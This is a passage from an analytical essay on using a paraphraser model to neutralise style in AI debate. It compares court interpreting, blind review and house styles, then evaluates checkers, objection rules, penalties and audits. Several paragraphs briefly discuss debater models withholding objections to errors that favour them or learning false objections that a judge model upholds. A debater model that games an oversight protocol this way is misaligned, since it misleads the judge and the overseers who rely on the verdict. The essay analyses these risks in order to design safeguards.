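The two sets of rules conflict over manner but largely agree about the strength of a claim. The Washington rule on evasive answers is also a reason not to let a paraphraser add a note when a debater dodges a question. In court, demanding a proper answer is the lawyer's job, and in a debate the opponent could do it.

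Washington's manual also describes an experiment in which witnesses estimated higher speeds when asked about cars that had "smashed" into each other than when asked with a milder verb. Those asked with "smashed" also remembered broken glass that had not been there. A paraphraser that replaced "smashed" with "hit" could therefore change what a judge believes happened, even though it seems to change only the tone.

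Keeping to such rules takes skill. In *Specialised Experts in Court*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 50 professional Mandarin-English interpreters work on a simulated drug trial over Zoom, and scored how well they preserved hedges, fillers, politeness and other features of manner. Interpreters who waited for the speaker to pause scored higher than those who interpreted while the speaker was talking. Years of experience also correlated with higher scores, at 0.38 for lawyers' questions and 0.44 for the defendant's answers. Specialised training had no significant correlation with accuracy on lawyers' questions.

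One less experienced interpreter admitted leaving out many uses of "like" and "uh" because it was unclear whether they mattered. A paraphraser has the advantage of working from a finished text, but it would face the same uncertainty about any phrase its house style did not cover.

### Challenging an interpretation

Courts expect even qualified interpreters to make mistakes. In Washington, an interpreter who discovers a serious error must correct it on the record as soon as possible. A lawyer who knows the other language may challenge an interpretation. The interpreter then either accepts the correction or stands by the original wording and may explain why.

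Long proceedings require two interpreters, who take turns. The resting interpreter listens for errors in the interpretation of witness testimony. If that interpreter hears a serious error that nobody else raises, the two confer privately. If they cannot agree, they take the question to the judge.

A second listener is useful because interpreters don't always notice their own mistakes. The Washington manual cites a small study in which errors of meaning rose from 11 in the first 15 minutes of a one-hour session to 32 in the last 15. The errors began well before the interpreters became aware of them. A model doesn't get tired, but it can also make mistakes that it doesn't detect.

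The Federal Court of Australia's *Working with Interpreters (GPN-INTERP)* (2023) allows the court, on its own initiative or at a party's request, to ask an interpreter to correct, clarify, qualify or explain an interpretation at any time. The court can also remove the interpreter. An interpreter's duty to the court comes first, even when one side hires the interpreter. The court requires interpreters to address any corrections to the judge rather than to a lawyer or witness.

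These procedures have a weakness that a debate would not have. A lawyer who speaks only English cannot hear when an interpreter gets a Spanish answer wrong, and the original answer may be hard to recover later. The Australian rules specifically require a sound recording only when the court gives special permission to an interpreter who doesn't meet the usual requirements. A debate's original turns are in writing, in a language that everyone involved can read.

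### Hiding the author and leaving the text alone

Blind peer review deals with bias by withholding identities, without anyone rewriting the paper. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is.

In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) compared the two methods at a computer science conference. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, and each paper received two single-blind and two double-blind reviews. They estimated how much a well-known author or institution raised the odds of a favourable single-blind review, after adjusting for the double-blind reviewers' assessment of the paper's quality. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a paper that would otherwise have a 50% chance of a favourable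 review.

| What the reviewer could see | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Famous author | 1.63 | 62% |
| Top university | 1.58 | 61% |
| Top company | 2.10 | 68% |

Hiding the names removed a substantial advantage without changing the argument's wording. Because this adds no rewriting errors, the earlier break-even calculation implies that it is worth doing even if it corrects only a few decisions. However, the study can't show that the double-blind reviewers were more accurate, since an author's reputation might be a real clue to quality.

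Authors often leave other clues in their papers, such as the topic and the work they cite. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to guess who had written the papers. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Most reviewers did not guess, but those who did were right 72% to 85% of the time.

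Software can identify authors much more reliably than that. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a neural network to identify authors from a paper's text and reference list. It correctly attributed as many as 73% of papers when choosing among up to 2,000 possible authors. Similarly, trained classifiers identify which chatbot wrote an answer far more reliably than the chatbots themselves do.

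Blind review is a weaker precedent for debate than these results suggest. The conference reviewers were biased by names, which are easy to hide, but the bias that models showed when ranking medical answers came mostly from the answers themselves. Blind review also leaves bold type and an emphatic tone in place. It is a sensible first step when debaters come from different companies, but only rewriting deals with differences in style.

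### Which house-style rules change claims

Publishers use house styles mainly to make many writers' work consistent. Some rules, such as those about capital letters in headings, don't change what a text claims, but others do. Wikipedia has both kinds, in its *Manual of Style* and its *Neutral point of view* policy. The examples in this table are invented.

| Rule | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
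| Avoid contractions | "didn't" becomes "did not" | Wording only |
| Don't use bold type for emphasis | "**never**" becomes "never" | Formatting only |
| Avoid euphemisms | "passed away" becomes "died" | Usually wording only |
| Use neutral verbs for reporting speech | "The inspector revealed that" becomes "The inspector said that" | Removes the suggestion that the inspector was right |
| Avoid loaded labels, or attribute them | "The reckless driver" becomes "The driver" | Removes an accusation |
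| Attribute opinions | "The bridge was badly run" becomes "The inspector considered the bridge badly run" | Turns a claim about the bridge into one about the inspector's opinion |
| Give views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources | A minority theory gets one sentence | Changes how much of the case the reader sees |

A paraphraser can safely apply the first two rules to almost any turn, except inside quotations, and the third rarely does harm. The others require more care. "Reckless", like "pilfered" in the earlier example, may be part of the debater's case, and the paraphraser should keep it if the debater supports it with evidence.

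The rule on attribution is especially risky. Wikipedia's editors present opinions and seriously contested claims as someone's view but state uncontested facts directly, so they have to decide which claims are seriously contested. A paraphraser that wrote "this side alleges that the hanger was corroded" but "the truck crossed that morning" would give the judge a reason to doubt only the first claim. It should attribute both claims in the same way, or attribute neither.

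Giving views space in proportion to their support makes sense in an encyclopedia, because readers want to know what experts think. Doing so in a debate would prejudge the question the judge is supposed to decide. If the surprising answer is right, its defender needs at least as much space as the opponent.

Writers also have protections that debaters in a simple paraphrasing setup would lack. Book publishers and academic journals usually send authors the edited text before publication, so an author can restore a qualification that an editor cut. Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately but keeps earlier versions of each page, so other editors can compare them, object on a discussion page and restore the old wording.

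However, authors and copyeditors mostly both want a clear and accurate text, while a debater wants to win. Wikipedia is closer to debate in this respect, because people who disagree with an edit can challenge it too.

### The safeguards they share

All three practices rely on written rules, some access to the original and a way to object.

| Practice | Access to the original | Who can object | Main written rule |
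|---|---|---|---|
| Court interpreting | Anyone present who knows both languages | Judge, either party or a second interpreter | Add, omit and improve nothing |
| Double-blind review | Reviewers read the author's own text | Author, usually through the editor | Hide the name and leave the argument alone |
| Editing to a house style | Author and editor; the public on Wikipedia | Author before publication; other editors on Wikipedia | Follow the published style guide |

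Courts require interpreters to take an oath and usually to hold qualifications, but honest, qualified interpreters can still make the changes that Berk-Seligson and Hale found, often without knowing it. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same level of certification, yet how well they preserved the speaker's manner varied with their experience and way of working. A trusted paraphraser could make similar changes by accident.

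None of this research measured how many interpreting errors lawyers or judges catch, so a right to object may be less effective in court than it seems. Berk-Seligson also reports a dramatic increase in appeals over poor interpreting, which suggests that some objections come only after the verdict. Debaters could more easily object in time if both sides could compare the originals with the rewrites before the judge decides.

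## Checking that a rewrite says what the debater said

A debater will object to a mistake in a rewrite only if it notices the mistake and has a reason to correct it. Software can compare every turn with its rewrite before the debaters see it. The simplest checks are quick but miss the errors that matter most in a debate, and stricter ones risk rejecting good rewrites.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of a turn and its rewrite, their cosine similarity is

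$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The developer chooses a threshold and rejects any rewrite that scores below it.

An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows why this fails. A 44-word sentence about American grants says that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96 with the original, and changing it to "may not be available" gives 0.98. Any threshold that accepts the change of emphasis also accepts the negation. The score depends mostly on the other words, which are the same in all three versions.

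A real paraphrase changes many more words, so the developer has to set the threshold even lower. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) took similarities of 64% to 72% as a sign that reworded mathematical statements had kept their meaning. Scores from different embedding models are not strictly comparable, but a threshold that low would probably miss almost every changed "may".

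Better training solves only part of the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that a leading embedding model gave "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" a similarity of 0.81. Retraining the model on negated and hedged sentences lowered the score to 0.39. But the retraining also taught it to treat "I will probably go to school" as close in meaning to "I will go to school", which could make it worse at detecting a dropped "probably". Embedding similarity still takes little compute and can catch a rewrite that is garbled or about the wrong subject.

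### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment check on a whole turn asks whether both of these hold:

$$a \models P(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(a) \models a.$$

In the bridge debate, "would fail" entails "would probably fail", but not the reverse. If the paraphraser drops "probably", the original no longer entails the rewrite, and if it adds a hedge, the rewrite no longer entails the original. Checking entailment in both directions can therefore show whether a claim has become stronger or weaker.

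Applied strictly, the check also rejects changes that the developer wants. "Corrosion caused the collapse" does not entail that this is "absolutely undeniable", so the check would reject even the good rewrite of the bridge turn. The developer has to tell the checking model which kinds of wording the house style is meant to remove.

The checking model also has to understand words like "probably", and many models do so unreliably. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party is certain to be there. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on the questions where the right answer was "yes" and the other on those where it was "no". Only nine scored above 50%, mostly because the others strongly favoured one answer.

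The wording of the question caused many of the errors. When it began "Does it not follow that", average accuracy was 29%. On questions without a negation, Gemma 4 31B was right about 98% of the time for both valid and invalid inferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid inferences but also about a third of the invalid ones, so it would let some strengthened claims through. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these models may do better in normal use. A developer should phrase the question positively and test the checker on rewrites it should reject.

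Checks can also give different results when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways that should have kept them accurate, including paraphrasing, simplifying and using logically equivalent negations (for example, "not unsound" for "sound"). Scores on all six measures changed to some degree. AlignScore fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased summaries of European human-rights judgments. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but it too had trouble with equivalent negations.

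No human confirmed that GPT-4o's edits kept the meaning, so some of the lower scores may have been correct. The sources were also long documents, which are harder to check against than a 100-word turn. Still, the result suggests a risk for debate. If a check lowers the score for any rewording, it will tend to pass the rewrites that change least, which keep most of the debater's style.

### Comparing claim by claim

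A single verdict on a whole turn can hide one wrong claim among several correct ones. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid this by checking each claim separately. A language model first copies out the claims in a text word for word, so that it does not quietly correct them. A smaller model trained on entailment then compares each claim $c$ with up to 31 passages $k$ of the source, which range from the whole document down to a sixteenth of it. The score is

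$$\max_k P(\text{entailed} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradicted} \mid k, c).$$

The system flags the whole text if even one claim is clearly contradicted, and it records which passage counted against it. This method did better than others with similar computing needs on three of four test sets.

The method would need two changes for debate. It checks only whether the new text follows from the source, so the developer should also check whether the original's claims follow from the rewrite, to find omissions. The developer should also reject claims in the rewrite that the original doesn't support, even if it doesn't contradict them. A rule that looked only for contradictions would miss a dropped hedge, such as changing "the hanger would probably fail" to "the hanger would fail".

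It is not obvious how finely to divide a turn. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags, which divides naturally into two claims but could also yield "California exists". Dividing can also destroy the links between claims, and the annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) require each part to preserve any causal, conditional or comparative relation in the original sentence. For debate, a sensible unit is anything the opponent could attack separately, together with the reason given for it.

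The checker can then compare the original and the rewrite on a fixed list of commitments, the features of a claim that determine what would prove it wrong. Here is the result for the bad rewrite of the bridge turn.

| Commitment | Original | Bad rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The bridge held | Trucks crossed "without incident" | None |
| Modality | Would probably fail | Would fail | Claim is stronger |
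| Frequency | Every week for years | For years | Claim is vaguer |
| Scope | Pitting along the full length | Pitting on the hanger | Claim covers less |
| Cause | The steel had changed and the load had not | The load played no part | New claim |
| Number | 40 percent | About 40 percent | Claim is vaguer |

An exact-match check on numbers would have passed the last row, because "40 percent" is still there.

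Narrow questions like these help because models often miss small changes when they give only an overall verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The models graded each claim before and after small edits that human annotators agreed had overstated it. They changed their verdicts for 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as from "some" to "all", but for only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. They also changed their verdicts for 5.5% of harmless edits. The models saw only one version of a claim at a time, so a checker that compares both versions directly should notice more.

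### Kaliutau's test of model checkers

In November 2026, Kaliutau tested direct comparison on 80 passages of 47 to 262 words, about the length of a debate turn or somewhat longer. Each passage contained one planted change. Forty changes affected modality, such as "may" becoming "will", 29 affected frequency or quantity, and 11 affected precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent".

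Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original. The planted change always altered the meaning, so every approval in this table is a mistake. The models first saw a bare edit, in which only the planted change differed. They also saw a rewrite in which Gemma 4 31B copied the altered sentence exactly and reworded everything around it. Finally, they saw the same rewrite with a checklist in the prompt telling them to look for changes in facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause.

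| Checker | Bare edit approved | Rewrite approved | Approved with checklist | Rise from rewriting | Fall from checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 points | 54.5 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 points | 24.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 points | 76.0 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 | 34.2 points | 34.2 points |

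The last two columns use only passages on which the checker gave a usable verdict in both conditions. No checker rejected a rewrite after approving the bare edit. The checkers failed to return a usable verdict in 36 of 960 calls, which left five of the eight comparisons below the study's standard for completeness. But the missing verdicts could not have changed the direction of any effect.

A checker can detect a change and still approve it. One edit replaced "often" with "always" in the claim that people often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own but approved the rewrite containing it, with the explanation that this "minor" shift did not alter the overall meaning. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite. The checklist seems to help partly by specifying that such changes count.

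This is the best evidence so far that a developer should give the checker a list of specific questions instead of a general one about meaning, but a single annotator chose the passages and the edits, and one model wrote all the rewrites. That model was also the most lenient checker. It was not lenient only towards its own prose, since it had also approved 45% of the bare edits, but a developer would still be wise to have a different model check the paraphraser's work.

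Because Kaliutau planted the errors, the study does not show how often a paraphraser makes such errors or whether the ones it makes naturally are as easy to spot. A review of 24 of the rewrites found that 20 may also have changed the meaning in some other way, so the checklist may have rejected some rewrites for reasons unrelated to the planted edit.

Most importantly, nobody measured how often the checklist rejects good paraphrases. The only passages the checkers should have approved were originals with a heading added, so a checker that rejected every reworded passage would have scored perfectly. Before relying on a checklist, a developer should have people write faithful paraphrases of debate turns, then count how many the checker rejects.

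### A procedure for objections

The debaters know the arguments better than a weaker checker does, so they can look for what it missed. In court, lawyers can challenge an interpretation while the case is still going on. A similar procedure for debate might work like this:

1. After the automatic checks, software shows both debaters each original turn beside its rewrite.
2. Either debater may object by marking a span of the rewrite, marking the matching words in the original and choosing one type of change from the list of commitments. It may not add an argument.
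3. Each debater may make at most two objections per turn.
4. A third model, separate from the paraphraser and the checker, reads the two marked sentences and decides whether the commitment changed.
5. If it did, software restores the smallest piece of the original wording that repairs the claim, such as the word "probably".
6. The judge reads the corrected turn.

A simpler rule would skip the third model and restore the original wording after every objection. This could not introduce a new error, but it would let each debater recover two emphatic phrases per turn. Asking a third model for new wording would keep the style neutral but could change the meaning again. Using the third model only to decide objections, and restoring only a few words, limits both risks.

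### Who has a reason to object

An author would stay silent about an error in its favour, such as the rewrite that turned the truck side's guesses into facts.

The opponent can fill this gap because debate is zero-sum. If an error changes the author's chance of winning by $\Delta$, it changes the opponent's by $-\Delta$. The opponent gains by reporting the error if $\Delta$ is positive, and the author gains by reporting it if $\Delta$ is negative, so one side has a reason to report any error that affects the likely verdict.

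It isn't always obvious which side that is. The corrosion side might prefer to leave "the driver braked in the middle of the span" uncorrected and ask the truck side to prove it. The truck side would then have a reason to restore "could have". In the last round, the opponent can no longer attack an overstated claim, so it would be more likely to report the overstatement.

The argument holds only if the side with a reason to object notices the error, predicts its effect correctly and has an objection left. Debaters are often copies of the same model, so both may overlook the same error. A capable opponent is likely to notice a dropped "may", but it has to compare two versions of every turn while planning its reply.

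Debaters also have a reason to make false objections. The corrosion side might complain that removing "absolutely undeniable" weakened its claim. If the house style treats that phrase as tone, the third model should reject the complaint, but it will sometimes get such cases wrong. If there is no penalty for false objections, a debater's best strategy is therefore to make as many as it can.

A cost for failed objections would discourage this. If a successful objection raises the chance of winning by $g$, a failed one costs $c$ in the same units, and the third model upholds the objection with probability $p$, then objecting pays only when

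$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

Suppose an upheld objection gains the debater $g$ = 0.10, and the third model upholds 85% of valid objections and 20% of false ones. If the penalty for a rejected objection is 0.05, objecting is worthwhile only when the chance of being upheld is above 33%, so valid objections are worth making and false ones are not. If the penalty is 0.01, the threshold falls to 9% and both are worth making. But $g$ varies. With a penalty of 0.05, a valid objection that would gain only 0.005 is not worth making, so small errors would go unreported and could add up. The developer could lower the penalty for objections about hedges and numbers, which are easy to verify, and keep it high for objections about emphasis.

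During training, a debater could also learn which false objections the third model tends to uphold, much as the critic in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues learned quibbles that won some of the judge's votes. This is harder if debaters can't add arguments to their objections. The developer should still watch whether the share of upheld objections rises during training while the paraphraser stays the same.

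### Random audits

After the debate, people can compare a random sample of rewritten turns with the originals. This could reveal errors that the checker, the third model and both debaters missed, and show whether those errors favour one side.

Auditors need precise instructions, because even experts disagree about what counts as a change of meaning. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, showed four language researchers scientific claims beside rewritten versions, with the changed words highlighted. The researchers judged that the rewrite had kept the meaning in 81.8% of cases, but one found that the meaning had changed in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Estimating an error rate of 5% to within two points takes about 460 turns, and the estimate would be useless if auditors disagreed that much.

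The guidelines for that study include a helpful test for doubtful cases, which is whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. They also told annotators to ignore some changes that matter in a debate, such as the change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms", which they treated as the same factual claim. Debate audits would need a stricter rule for hedges, and at least two people should read each turn.

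A developer might also use audits to punish debaters for staying silent about helpful errors, but the penalty would have to be very large. If auditors check 2% of turns and an error is worth 0.10 to the debater, the penalty must exceed $0.10/0.02 = 5$, or five times the value of winning a debate. It would also fall on debaters that hadn't noticed the paraphraser's mistake. Withholding the reward from any debate in which auditors find a serious error would be fairer, though a weaker deterrent. The audit results would be more useful for improving the paraphraser and its checker than for deterring debaters.

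### Ten hedged claims

This example uses invented error rates to show how these steps work together. Suppose a debate contains ten hedged claims, and the paraphraser changes the certainty of four. That is close to the rate Belem and colleagues found for scientific sentences when they told models to preserve certainty.

A checker with a checklist catches three of the four errors and wrongly flags one of the six intact claims. Software restores the original hedge in all four flagged claims, which leaves one error. The side hurt by this error notices it and objects 80% of the time, and the third model upholds 75% of those objections, so objections correct the error 60% of the time. On average, 0.4 errors reach the judge instead of four.

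The table compares this with two weaker arrangements. The last column assumes that errors in different claims are independent.

| Arrangement | Errors after rewriting | After checking | After objections | Chance that at least one reaches the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist and a separate third model | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 34% |
| No checklist, so the checker catches one error in four | 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 72% |
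| Checklist, but the checker also decides objections | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 61% |

In the bottom row, the same model rechecks an error it already missed and changes its verdict only one time in eight.

The result also depends on what happens to flagged claims. If the paraphraser rewrote each one until it passed, each new attempt could introduce an error that the checker misses. With these rates, one in six of the claims that passed would be wrong, or about 1.7 in ten instead of one. Restoring the hedge is safer. But if the checker flagged five of the six intact claims instead of one, restoring would bring back most of the debater's own phrasing, so the missing figure for how often the checker flags good paraphrases matters.

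Some errors left in a rewrite don't change the verdict. When Wu and colleagues had models judge whether a table or figure supported a claim, more cautious wording raised the estimated probability of support by about 2 to 9 percentage points but seldom changed accuracy significantly. A debate judge without such evidence to check may depend more on the wording.

Suppose one in five changes of certainty is a serious error of the kind in the earlier break-even calculation. Without checks, 57% of debates would contain at least one, and these errors would turn about 14 correct verdicts into wrong ones in 100 debates. Style caused ten wrong verdicts in that example, so the paraphraser would do more harm than good even if it corrected them all. With the checklist and a separate third model, about 8% of debates would contain a serious error. The paraphraser would then cause about two wrong verdicts,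 so it would do more good than harm if it corrected three of the ten.
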